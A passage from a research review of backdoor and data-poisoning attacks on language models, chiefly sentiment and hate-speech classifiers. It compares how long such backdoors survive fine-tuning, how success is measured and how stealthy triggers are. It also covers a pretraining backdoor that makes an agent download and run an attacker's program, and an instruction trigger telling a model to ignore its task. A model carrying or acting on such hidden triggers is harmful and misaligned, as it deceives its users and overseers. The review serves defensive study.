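The higher learning rate accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Raising it alone cut RIPPLES' success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 65.0%, while a smaller batch alone left it at 99.7%. As a countermeasure, Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning close to the highest learning rate at which training remains stable. However, this lowered the untampered model's accuracy on SST-2 from 92.9% to 90.9%, and at least half of the RIPPLES attacks still worked.

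The backdoor held up better on OLID than on SST-2. The testers inserted one trigger per SST-2 sentence and three per OLID tweet, which is about one for every 11 words in both, so trigger density can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the target label, "not offensive", covers two thirds of OLID, so a weakened trigger can more easily produce it. The untampered model's flip rate under these settings was also higher on OLID, at 13.9% against 6.3% on SST-2.

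Spam detection resisted the attack even at the ordinary learning rate. When the attacker knew the Enron email dataset, RIPPLES reached a flip rate of 57.8% and kept macro F1 at 98.8%, against 99.0% for an untampered model. RIPPLe alone reached 0.4%, the same as no attack. Plain poisoning had a flip rate of 97.1% but a macro F1 of 41.0%, as expected from a model that labels nearly every email legitimate. Poisoning through another spam dataset, Lingspam, gave RIPPLES a flip rate of 60.5%, but macro F1 fell to 68.8%, a drop users would notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam, such as repeated get-rich-quick schemes and drug offers, are too strong for one odd word to outweigh.

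In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) examine where in the network tuning erases the backdoor. BERT processes a text through a stack of layers, and tuning mostly changes the upper ones. An attack that trains only the final output stores much of the backdoor in those upper layers. Their method, LWP, makes the lower layers respond to the trigger too. When they took a prediction from each layer of a tuned model, the backdoor had weakened only near the top.

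Li and colleagues used a learning rate five times the one in Kurita and colleagues' first test. On SST-2, LWP kept a flip rate of 56.5% with known data and 51.0% when the poisoning used IMDB. RIPPLe fell to 18.0% and 16.0%, and an untampered model scored 8.9%. The comparison somewhat favors LWP because Li and colleagues did not replace the trigger's representation, the step that made RIPPLES the most durable attack in Kurita and colleagues' tests.

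### General-purpose models on four tasks

Two attacks from 2021, NeuBA and POR, poison a general-purpose model so that every triggered text produces nearly the same internal representation. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The similarity between a text and its triggered version was 0.97 in a clean model and 0.08 in a poisoned one. In the poisoned model, different triggered texts had a similarity of 0.99 to each other, so any classifier built on it will tend to give them all the same label.

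The attacker doesn't know which label that will be, and so plants several triggers with different representations. Cui and colleagues, who built OpenBackdoor, tested the published NeuBA and POR models by tuning them on four clean datasets. They fed each trigger to the tuned model, took the prediction as that trigger's label, and averaged attack success over the triggers that produced the target label. A real attacker would have to probe the live filter in the same way. Results fluctuated so much that they averaged five runs. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

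| Tuned on | NeuBA, one trigger | POR, one trigger | NeuBA, three triggers | POR, three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 73.4% (90.9%) | 69.0% (90.4%) | 65.3% (91.3%) | 90.7% (90.3%) |
| HSOL | 79.8% (95.3%) | 11.2% (95.4%) | 64.1% (95.4%) | 68.5% (95.3%) |
| AG's News (topics) | 2.1% (93.8%) | 1.3% (93.9%) | 2.9% (94.0%) | 14.0% (93.8%) |
| Lingspam | 1.0% (99.2%) | 0.2% (99.4%) | 0.5% (99.6%) | 17.5% (99.3%) |

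NeuBA worked on both sentiment and hate speech, but neither it nor POR worked on news or spam. POR's 11.2% on HSOL is only about three points above the floor for a rare word on that dataset. Zhao and colleagues write that such backdoors stay "dormant and intact" through tuning, which overstates these results. A user could not tell which backdoors had survived from the models' accuracy, which was normal on all four tasks.

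### Clean tuning in both directions

Cui and colleagues also poisoned finished classifiers with one dataset and tuned them on another for the same task. They argue that this is more realistic than tuning on the dataset the attacker used, since a user would have little reason to train twice on the same texts.

The experiments used six attacks. RIPPLES and LWP are described above. EP changes only the model's representation of the trigger word. SOS hides a combination of trigger words in an ordinary-looking sentence, TrojanLM has a language model write a sentence around the trigger words, and LWS replaces words with near-synonyms that it learns to choose. The tables give attack success rate (ASR), with clean accuracy in brackets.

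| Attack | SST-2, no tuning | IMDB, then SST-2 | SST-2, then IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 100% (91.1%) | 100% (91.7%) | 16.8% (93.0%) |
| SOS | 100% (90.6%) | 93.1% (91.6%) | 10.5% (92.7%) |
| EP | 100% (90.8%) | 100% (92.0%) | 20.2% (93.9%) |
| LWP | 90.1% (91.9%) | 90.6% (91.3%) | 61.0% (85.6%) |
| LWS | 100% (91.6%) | 94.4% (91.3%) | 77.1% (92.0%) |
| TrojanLM | 97.3% (89.4%) | 70.1% (91.4%) | 92.7% (93.5%) |

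| Attack | HSOL, no tuning | OLID, then HSOL | HSOL, then OLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 100% (94.8%) | 3.9% (94.9%) | 100% (84.9%) |
| SOS | 100% (95.8%) | 100% (95.8%) | 100% (83.0%) |
| EP | 100% (95.3%) | 100% (95.7%) | 100% (85.0%) |
| LWP | 94.2% (95.8%) | 92.0% (95.8%) | 72.4% (84.5%) |
| LWS | 97.3% (95.7%) | 92.4% (95.5%) | 97.4% (84.9%) |
| TrojanLM | 100% (95.2%) | 60.3% (95.5%) | 97.3% (83.1%) |

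RIPPLES, SOS and EP almost stop working when the user fine-tunes on IMDB, but they lose none of their effectiveness when the model moves from HSOL to OLID. An accuracy of 83% to 85% is normal for OLID, where Chen and colleagues' untampered BERT scored 84.9%, even though it is lower than HSOL's 95%. The only suspicious accuracy is LWP's 85.6% on IMDB, which is six to eight points below that of the other attacks.

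The tables don't reliably show which attack is most persistent, because the tuning settings differed. Following the original papers, Cui and colleagues tuned RIPPLES, SOS, EP and TrojanLM in batches of four texts and the other two in batches of 32. They also gave LWP five times the usual learning rate, which may explain its poor accuracy. LWS and TrojanLM also alter the text heavily. Their triggered texts scored 50.0 and 7.1 respectively on a 100-point scale of similarity to the original SST-2 sentence, against 93.2 for RIPPLES. There is no clean-model baseline for either attack, so the altered text could account for some of their apparent persistence on IMDB.

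### Dataset size or text length?

Cui and colleagues conclude that tuning on a large dataset, or testing on long texts, greatly reduces ASR. The move from SST-2 to IMDB is consistent with both claims. IMDB has 22,500 training reviews to SST-2's 6,920, and its reviews are 12 times as long. Because size and length increase together, this comparison can't separate their effects. The move from HSOL to OLID is a smaller change. OLID has about twice as many texts, which are 1.7 times as long, and most of the attacks remained as effective after the move.

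The general-purpose models fit less well. Cui and colleagues say the backdoors in these models survive on SST-2 and HSOL because those datasets are the smallest and have the shortest texts. Their texts are the shortest, but Lingspam is the smallest dataset, with 2,604 training emails. Size could explain why the backdoors fail on AG's News, which has 108,000 training texts averaging 38 words, and length could explain why they fail on Lingspam, whose emails average 695 words. Each explanation would then be based on a single dataset. The task itself may also be part of the reason, since AG's News has four classes instead of two and Kurita and colleagues' attack also worked less well on spam.

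The RIPPLES result from OLID to HSOL contradicts this explanation. HSOL is half the size of OLID and its tweets are shorter, so the backdoor should survive, but ASR is only 3.9%. Clean models showed 7.8% for rare words on HSOL, so there is no sign of a backdoor. SOS and EP stayed at 100% after the same move. Cui and colleagues don't report the ASR of RIPPLES on OLID before tuning, so the poisoning may have failed from the start. TrojanLM is also an exception, because in both tasks its backdoor survives better when the user's dataset is the larger one with the longer texts.

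Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence on length. They poisoned models with SST-2, tuned them on IMDB, and varied the number of triggers in each test review. LWP's flip rate rose from 15.0% with one trigger to 40.4% with five and 55.7% with ten, while plain poisoning's rose from 11.0% to 37.0%. Adding triggers to a test review can't restore anything that tuning erased, which means that much of the backdoor survived tuning but one trigger in 230 words was too weak to activate it.

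Their SST-2 results may also be evidence against dataset size as the explanation. They appear to have used the GLUE version of SST-2, since they mention GLUE's hidden test labels and give an average length of ten words. That version includes phrases cut from the sentences and has about 67,000 training texts, more than IMDB. If they did use it, LWP survived better on the larger dataset (51.0% from IMDB to SST-2, 15.0% the other way), and the shorter texts are the more likely reason.

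Their spam results suggest the opposite. With a single trigger per email, LWP reached an ASR of 79.2% when it moved from Enron to Lingspam and 2.4% when it moved from Lingspam to Enron. Lingspam has the longer emails, so if only length mattered, ASR would be lower there. Enron has over 30,000 emails, more than ten times as many as Lingspam, and ASR was lower after tuning on this larger dataset. Email length and dataset size probably both matter. ASR can be low because tuning removed the backdoor or because the surrounding words outweigh the trigger, and the published tables don't separate the two.

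An experiment could separate the effects of dataset size and text length by poisoning one model on SST-2 and fine-tuning copies of it on four versions of IMDB. Each version would have either 6,920 or 22,500 reviews, left whole or cut to about 19 words. Someone would have to recheck the labels of the shortened reviews, since the cut may remove the opinion. In half of the runs, every copy should get the same number of training steps, because a larger dataset normally also means longer training. Repeating the tests with restaurant or product reviews, matched in number and length, would show the effect of subject matter.

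Every copy should then be tested on the same two sets of triggered texts, one of SST-2 sentences and one of IMDB reviews. If ASR is low on both, tuning has erased the backdoor. If it is low only on the reviews, the surrounding text is weakening the trigger's effect. Measuring ASR before tuning, using a clean model as a baseline and repeating each run would also resolve cases like the 3.9% result.

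### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) used clean tuning as one of several defences against plain poisoning, RIPPLES and LWS. The attacks' target label was "negative", and each model was tuned on the dataset the attacker had used. On SST-2, 14 of the 15 combinations of model and attack still had an ASR of at least 97.8% after tuning, with clean accuracies of 91% to 95%. The exception was plain poisoning of ALBERT, where the ASR was 38.0%. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so tuning changes the lower layers too, but RIPPLES and LWS still had ASRs of about 99% on it.

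On IMDB, ASR after tuning was between 80.9% and 83.8% in 14 of the 15 combinations. The similarity across three different attacks suggests a common cause. Clean accuracy after tuning was also about four to six points lower than with the two defences that did not change the weights. Cutting off each review after its beginning would produce both effects, because it would remove some of the opinion and some of the triggers.

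After BERT was tuned on SST-2, the trigger phrase "a crimson echo" kept an ASR of 99.5%, while "james bond" fell from 83% to 19.8% and "the silver quill" fell from 100% to 4.0%. Das and colleagues found that the model relied mainly on one word in each phrase, such as "crimson" or "bond". James Bond appears in film reviews, including one of the SST-2 sentences that Kurita and colleagues print, so clean tuning would weaken that trigger. It is less obvious why "quill" failed when "crimson" survived.

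All the classifiers in these tests are from the BERT generation. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) used newer small language models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They planted backdoors using SST-2, then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data. Each cell shows ASR before and after fine-tuning.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | LLaMA3.2, 1 billion |
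|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, rare words | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| Trigger chosen for immediate success | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Direct editing of weights (BadEdit) | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| Trigger chosen to survive tuning (P-Trojan) | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Clean accuracy after tuning was between 90% and 95% throughout. P-Trojan applies RIPPLe's idea to the trigger instead of the weights, by searching for a trigger whose poisoning gradient points in a similar direction to the clean gradient. In one comparison, the cosine similarity of the two gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for a plain trigger.

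Plain backdoors did much worse here than in Das and colleagues' tests, though both groups tuned on SST-2. The target output may be part of the reason. Cui, Han and colleagues trained their models to answer triggered reviews with a refusal ("sorry, I cannot answer that") instead of a false sentiment label. No clean example has a refusal as its answer, so each one trains the model away from refusing, whereas "negative" is the right answer for about half of SST-2. The table is therefore weak evidence of how long a label-flipping backdoor would last in the same models. It also can't show that larger models lose backdoors more easily, because the three models had triggers of different lengths (3, 10 and 15 tokens).

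Among recent work, the same study comes closest to testing a move between sentiment datasets. P-Trojan's ASR was still 100% after the user retrained the model on SST-5, where reviews have five grades instead of two. Cui, Han and colleagues don't report results for the plain backdoor on SST-5.

Recent results are mixed when a poisoned model is moved to a different task. In Das and colleagues' test, BadPre, an attack on general-purpose models, had an ASR of 99.1% and a clean accuracy of 94.0% after tuning on SST-2. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the length of the input and makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. Tuning the model to classify AG's News reduced ASR to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor.

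Cui, Han and colleagues then trained their SST-2 models on programming and mathematics problems. P-Trojan's ASR stayed at 99% or 100%, but they had mixed clean SST-2 examples into the new training data, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. These examples helped preserve the backdoor as well as the model's skill at sentiment analysis. Without them, the larger Qwen model's ASR was 67% instead of 100%, and its accuracy on SST-2 was 80.8% instead of 87.8%.

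## Experiments with instruction-tuned language models

A BERT classifier can output only a fixed set of labels, whereas an instruction-tuned language model, which has been trained to follow written requests, answers in text. Given a review and the instruction "Is this review positive?", it writes "yes" or "no". With a different instruction, the same weights can sort hateful posts from harmless ones. A backdoor planted through one task may therefore work on others, and the trigger can be in the instruction instead of the review or post. Testers also have to decide which written answers count as the target label.

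### The same trigger in the text and in the instruction

Xu and colleagues poisoned FLAN-T5, LLaMA 2 and GPT-2 models with 80 million to 70 billion parameters. They used SST-2, HateSpeech, a set of tweets labelled by emotion and a set of questions labelled by type. Every poisoned example kept its correct label, and most experiments altered 1% of the training set, which is 69 examples for SST-2 and 77 for HateSpeech. In the instruction attacks, they changed only the instruction that came with the review or post.

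The table gives results for FLAN-T5, averaged over three runs, with clean accuracy in brackets. An untampered model scored 95.6% on SST-2 and 92.1% on HateSpeech.

| Trigger | SST-2 | HateSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence in the text | 13.7% (95.6%) | 52.6% (92.3%) |
| Text in biblical style | 12.3% (95.7%) | 42.6% (92.4%) |
| Text in an uncommon syntax | 29.7% (95.7%) | 64.8% (92.3%) |
| BITE's words in the text | 53.8% (95.8%) | 71.0% (92.1%) |
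| Fixed sentence added to the instruction | 48.0% (96.0%) | 84.6% (91.9%) |
| Fixed sentence replacing the instruction | 63.4% (96.1%) | 84.9% (91.9%) |
| Instruction in biblical style | 97.1% (95.8%) | 94.1% (92.3%) |
| Instruction in an uncommon syntax | 90.9% (95.4%) | 82.7% (92.1%) |
| Unrelated question replacing the instruction | 96.2% (95.7%) | 97.9% (92.1%) |
| New instruction written by ChatGPT | 99.3% (95.6%) | 94.5% (92.3%) |

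The fixed sentence allows the fairest comparison because its wording hardly changes between rows. On SST-2, the attack succeeds 13.7% of the time when the sentence is inside the review, 48.0% when it is added to the instruction and 63.4% when it replaces the instruction. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models pay more attention to instructions than to the text that follows.

The training data may offer a simpler explanation. Xu and colleagues appear to have used one standard instruction per dataset. If so, nearly every clean SST-2 example begins or ends with the same words, and any other instruction identifies an example as poisoned. That would explain why a question about getting into a PhD programme works about as well as a carefully written instruction. If volunteers had phrased each task in dozens of ways, an unfamiliar instruction would stand out less, and the attack might need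 more poisoned examples.

Attack success is higher on HateSpeech than on SST-2 for every trigger placed in the text, but much of the gap comes from HateSpeech's floor of about 35%. Success differs little between the datasets for the strongest instruction attacks. Some triggers still work much better on one dataset than the other. For example, a phrase telling the model to ignore the instruction and flip its answer reached 100% on HateSpeech and 7.6% on SST-2.

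The paper gives conflicting target labels for the attack on HateSpeech. Its appendix lists "Is Hateful", while the main text describes an attacker who wants "Not Harmful". The scores fit the main text, since a classifier that called 35% of harmless posts hateful could not be 92% accurate.

Someone posting abuse on a platform can't change the instruction, which the platform writes, so only the first four rows apply to that attacker. The best result among them is BITE's 71.0%. An instruction trigger works only if the attacker can choose the prompt or the victim copies a poisoned instruction from a shared collection. In the second case, the backdoor would affect every text the victim classifies, so the victim would probably notice that the filter had stopped catching anything.

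### What carries over to other tasks

Xu and colleagues describe their attacks as transferable on the basis of three experiments, which measure different things.

One experiment used the instruction that ChatGPT had written for SST-2 to poison new models on the other three datasets. On HateSpeech, this instruction had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than every trigger placed in the text, so its ASR was above 71%, even though its wording is about reviews. An attacker can therefore reuse one instruction for both tasks. However, each model was trained on poisoned examples of its own task, so the result does not show a backdoor transferring from sentiment analysis to hate speech detection.

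In another experiment, they tested poisoned models on 15 datasets that were not used in the poisoning, including film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), news topics and several tests of reasoning about sentences. None of the 15 concerns hate speech, so the experiment can't show whether a model poisoned through film reviews would let abusive text through. They did test the opposite direction by running the HateSpeech model on film reviews. They present the results as a chart and describe the success rates as high.

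Xu and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it was the target label of the original dataset, whatever the new task was, so a success in that chart is not always a wrong classification. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether a bad film review is positive has made a damaging mistake. If it answers "not harmful" instead, its backdoor is active, but a program expecting "positive" or "negative" would probably reject the answer.

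The third experiment continued training poisoned models on clean data from another dataset. The ASR of a model poisoned through SST-2 fell from 99.3% to 78.9% after training on HateSpeech, while that of a model poisoned through HateSpeech fell from 100% to 97.5% after training on SST-2. Xu and colleagues report no significant decrease in any combination, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-point drop, even allowing for a spread of about eight points between runs. The backdoor still worked on most triggered inputs in both cases. The scores appear to come from the original task, so they measure how well the backdoor survives training on a new task, not whether it affects that task.

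### One phrase across sentiment and toxicity

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested a backdoor on tasks that the model had not seen in training. They trained T5, a Google language model, on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, five for sentiment and five for toxicity. The trigger was the name "James Bond", and the attack was meant to make the model label any text containing it as positive or harmless. They put poisoned examples into three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets. They then tested the model on 13 other datasets, four for sentiment and nine for toxicity, using negative or toxic texts in which they had replaced names with "James Bond".

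With 100 poisoned examples whose labels had been changed, about 2% of the training data, the model misclassified an average of 92.8% of texts containing the trigger phrase. When the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, the average was 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change. Other trigger phrases also worked, including "this talentless actor", which the model learned to classify as positive.

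The averages hide a difference between the two tasks that one of the side experiments reveals. Wan and colleagues normally chose poisoned examples that mention the trigger often and that a clean model considers very negative. They compared this with picking examples at random, using 100 examples with changed labels:

| Choice of poisoned examples | Held-out sentiment tasks | Held-out toxicity tasks |
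|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8% | 37.7% |
| Chosen | 69.2% | 70.7% |

A backdoor can therefore spread easily to new sentiment tasks but much less to new toxicity tasks, or equally to both, depending on which examples carry it. Wan and colleagues think the toxicity datasets differ more from one another than the sentiment datasets do. Neither row averages close to 92.8%, so these figures probably come from a different model or training run, and the gap between the tasks may also vary.

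Wan and colleagues poisoned both sentiment and toxicity tasks, so their experiment shows that a backdoor carries over to unfamiliar datasets, but not that it crosses from sentiment to toxicity. They could have tested that by poisoning only the three sentiment datasets and measuring the nine toxicity tasks separately. The chart from Xu and colleagues covers only transfer from hate speech to film reviews. Neither the experiment nor the chart shows whether poisoned film reviews can make a hate speech filter miss hate speech, which is the more worrying direction.

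Larger models were easier to poison. The version with 3 billion weights had more than twice the misclassification rate of the one with 770 million, and Xu and colleagues saw a similar tendency in FLAN-T5. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as a concern because the field keeps building bigger models. But Wan and colleagues found the reverse when they tried to make the model fail at tasks of every kind, such as summarising and answering questions. The trigger lowered the smallest model's performance by 36.9 points and that of the largest, with 11 billion weights, by 25.0 points.

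### Human-feedback training and examples in the prompt

Most chatbots go through a further stage of training guided by people's ratings of answers. Xu and colleagues poisoned the base and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, of which only the chat version had been through this stage. They also tried adding two correctly answered examples per label to the prompt. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

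| Model | SST-2 | HateSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.5% | 83.3% |
| Base, with examples in the prompt | 48.6% | 64.3% |
| Chat | 76.3% | 45.6% |
| Chat, with examples in the prompt | 42.2% | 28.5% |

The chat model resisted poisoning better, especially on HateSpeech. If LLaMA 2 misses about as many hateful posts as FLAN-T5 does, most of the remaining 45.6% attack success rate is ordinary classification error. Training a model to avoid harmful content may make its hate speech classification harder to poison than its classification of film reviews, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

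The poisoning came after the human-feedback training, so the result is about how hard it is to poison a finished chat model. It doesn't show that such training removes a backdoor already present in the base model. The examples in the prompt, by contrast, weakened existing backdoors. They require almost nothing from the user, but ASR was still 42% to 64% on three of the four combinations, which is far from safe.

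### Newer models as sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Backdoors work just as well in recent small open models. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters to return a label and a short reason for it. Their five datasets include SST-2, Rotten Tomatoes and the Jigsaw toxic comments. They tested four kinds of inserted trigger, with three runs for each combination. ASR was at least 98.7% throughout, and clean accuracy ranged from 84.0% to 96.8%. ASR was too close to 100% to reveal any difference between sentiment and toxicity tasks.

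*BadJudge* (2025) attacked guardrails, the language models that screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content, and caused misclassification in 83% of cases. Guardrails do a job similar to content moderation, except that the text they screen may come from a chatbot rather than a person.

An old problem with backdoor attacks on sentiment analysis is that strangers writing complaints won't insert the attacker's trigger. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, used a topic as the trigger, which avoids this problem. They poisoned 10% of a tweet sentiment dataset so that a model trained on it would label any tweet about AI as negative. Ordinary tweets about AI would activate the backdoor without anyone's cooperation, and a company that tracks public opinion with the model would report hostility that isn't there.

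The attack success rate was 99.7% on Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights and 100% on Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Accuracy on the unmodified test set rose from 56.5% to 73.8% for Qwen2.5 and from 52.0% to 72.6% for Gemma 3. The task has three labels, so these scores are more impressive than they would be with only positive and negative. Wu and colleagues argue that such gains would tempt developers to adopt the poisoned data. However, the baseline models had no training on the task. Clean tweets would have improved them too, perhaps by more, so the rise doesn't show that the poison did no harm. Wu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

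The topic survives rewriting, which matters because developers now often use a language model to generate new training data from old. When Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase poisoned exam questions, all the rare-word triggers disappeared, but the AI topic remained in at least 99.6% of cases. On the tweets, ASR was still 100% for both models after training on generated examples. Poisoned preference data, which teach a model to favour one answer over another, were much less effective, and ASR never exceeded 30%.

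### Toxicity in six languages

A platform with users in many countries may run a single model on all their posts. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) tested whether poisoning training data in one language affects how a model handles other languages. They trained three models to grade toxicity on a four-step scale, with the token "cf" as the trigger. For ethical reasons, they made neutral sentences look toxic instead of hiding toxic ones, so their results concern an attacker who wants harmless posts removed. The table shows ASR by test language when they poisoned only English sentences.

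| Model | Poison rate | English | Spanish | German | Italian | Hindi | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion weights | 3.3% | 51.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.3% | 69.0% | 14.0% | 45.4% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 2.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.0% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 3.3% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 82.8% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
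| Gemma, 7 billion | 4.2% | 71.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Unpoisoned models scored below 1% in every language, so the high scores come from the backdoors. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to each model's design and the mix of languages in its earlier training. Neither factor can explain the last two rows, where transfer in the same model drops from almost complete to none even though the amount of poison increases. The runs used a range of learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, which may matter more than the model or the poison rate. The experiment shows that a backdoor can transfer between languages, but it doesn't establish the conditions under which this happens.

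The poison rate is a share of the data for all six languages combined. At 3.3%, the attacker altered 800 sentences, which is about a fifth of the English data if each language has an equal share.

Unlike most attacks, these often lowered clean accuracy noticeably, sometimes in languages other than the poisoned one. With 3.3% poison, all of it in English, Llama 3.1 lost between 7 and 18 points of accuracy in each of the six languages. In Aya Expanse, the damage was mostly limited to the poisoned language. At a poison rate of 4.2%, its accuracy on ordinary English sentences fell from 85.8% to 69.8%, while its average over the six languages fell only from 79.2% to 76.4%. A platform that checks only the average could miss the drop in English. The control for Gemma is less useful, because the unpoisoned model scored 64.8% in English and a poisoned one scored 86.5%. Poison is unlikely to have improved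 the classifier by about 22 points, so the two models' training probably differed in other ways.

*BadLingual* (2025) uses the language of the input as the trigger, so that a model misbehaves whenever the input is in German, for example. In a moderation system, anyone posting in German would set off such a backdoor without knowing it.

### What counts as success when the model writes its answer

When a classifier has only two labels, any error on a text outside the target class assigns it the target label, so every such error counts as a successful attack. An instruction-tuned language model can also refuse, ramble or output a third label. Harmful failures of this kind may not be counted, and the score also depends on the rule used to convert answers into labels.

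*BadTemplate* (2026), which tests an attack on SST-2 and four other datasets, counts an attack as successful when the target label appears anywhere in the model's answer, and it measures clean accuracy with the same kind of search. This causes no problem for one-word answers, but in a full sentence the search would also find "positive" in "not positive" and "hateful" in "not hateful". *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses a looser test, even for its classification tasks, and accepts an answer if its similarity to the expected text exceeds 0.85 on BERTScore, which compares the internal representations of words. Two sentences that differ only in "good" and "bad" can score high on this measure, so a high score is weaker evidence of a flipped label than an exact match.

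Some "sentiment" attacks try to control the tone of what a model writes about a subject, rather than how it labels other people's opinions. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reran one that was meant to make models write negatively about Joe Biden. No model gave a negative answer. This result is not evidence about review classifiers, because it comes from a different task with a different measure.

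Liu and Zou report two success rates for the same attack. The first is the usual share of triggered texts that get the target label. The second counts only those that also pass a check on the model's stated reason, which is closer to what an attacker achieves on a system with human reviewers. Wu and colleagues subtract the base model's ASR from the ASR after training. This measure resembles ASRD, but the base model has had no training on the task, so the difference includes any change that clean training would have made.

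### Poison in pretraining, and counting one hit in 32

Most of the attacks above poison the data for a particular task or for instruction tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, instead mixed poisoned text into the web pages used for pretraining. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that write computer commands. The backdoor makes the agent write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. In the main test, the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur in an ordinary request.

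The largest model, with 4 billion weights, had a reported ASR of 92.7% at the end of training. To get this figure, Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers for each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if *any* of them contained the command. They also give the share of single answers that contained it:

| Model size | Success in at least one of 32 answers | Success per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
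| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

They justify the first measure by arguing that an agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent, but a hate speech filter usually gives one answer per post, so the second column is closer to the ASR in the rest of the literature. The first measure would matter if the filter's answers varied at random and someone could keep reposting a rejected message.

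One measure also can't be calculated from the other. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model wrote the command in 1.8% of answers. If every answer had that chance of success, about 44% of prompts would get at least one success in 32 answers. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in a small number of prompts or training runs.

Clean models never wrote the command, so even the lower figure of 50.9% is due entirely to the backdoor.

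The poisoned 0.1% of the corpus amounts to roughly half a million documents, given that 50,000 documents made up 0.01%. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the command appeared within 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts, and with 250 documents it never appeared in any of five runs. Souly and colleagues' figure of about 250 documents therefore doesn't hold for every backdoor. Nobody in these studies has planted a false sentiment or hate speech label through pretraining. A backdoor that produces a one-word label might need less poison than one that produces a full command, or it might disappear more easily when the model later learns the task from clean examples.

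## How stealth is measured by software and by human readers

Researchers measure stealth separately because the attack success rate (ASR) does not account for how a triggered text looks. An attack can score 100% even if it fills posts with stray tokens that anyone glancing at the training data would spot.

### What has to go unnoticed, and by whom

An attacker who releases a dataset, rather than only a finished model, needs the poisoned training examples to pass inspection. Yan, Gupta and Ren, who devised the BITE attack, consider a developer who reads some of the training texts to check their quality. This reader sees the labels as well as the texts, and sees many examples together, so a sentence that looks harmless on its own may look suspicious when it keeps recurring.

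The triggered text must also escape detection when the attacker submits it to the deployed classifier. A program may screen it first, and people may read it afterwards. In hate speech detection, a successful trigger keeps the post out of the moderators' queue, so an odd-looking trigger may not matter until another user reports the post.

Finally, the model has to behave normally on texts that don't come from the attacker. Clean accuracy measures part of this, but it can miss a backdoor triggered by ordinary phrases, because those phrases may be rare in the test set.

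Cui and colleagues add a separate requirement, validity, which means that the triggered text should keep its original meaning. Validity can conflict with stealth, since a fluent rewrite of an abusive post may look natural because it has lost the abuse.

### Perplexity, grammar errors and similarity

Perplexity comes from a language model, usually GPT-2, that reads a text word by word and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text *T* of *m* words,

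PPL(*T*) = [*p*(*w*₁) · *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) · … · *p*(*w*ₘ | *w*₁ … *w*ₘ₋₁)]^(−1/*m*)

A perplexity of 200 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely words. The stealth score is the average perplexity of the triggered texts minus that of the originals, so a positive number means the trigger made the texts less predictable.

The size of this change depends heavily on the original text. Suppose the attacker inserts a token to which the language model gives a probability of one in a million, and the other words keep their probabilities. The token raises perplexity by about 150 points in a 14-word tweet with an original perplexity of 200, but by only 7 points in a 232-word review with the same original perplexity. In a 14-word tweet full of slang, with an original perplexity of 2,000, it adds about 1,030 points.

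A rule-based grammar checker counts the errors in each text before and after the trigger is added. To measure similarity, an encoder turns the two versions into vectors *u* and *v*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|). Cui and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder and multiply the cosine by 100.

Scores with similar names aren't always comparable. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) also reports a "USE" score, but calculates it with a different encoder. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) converts the angle between two vectors into a score, 1 − angle/π. Vectors at right angles score 0.5 on this scale but have a cosine of 0, so low similarity looks better than it would as a cosine. All the triggers in *BadNL* scored above 0.8, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.81.

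### Detectable triggers

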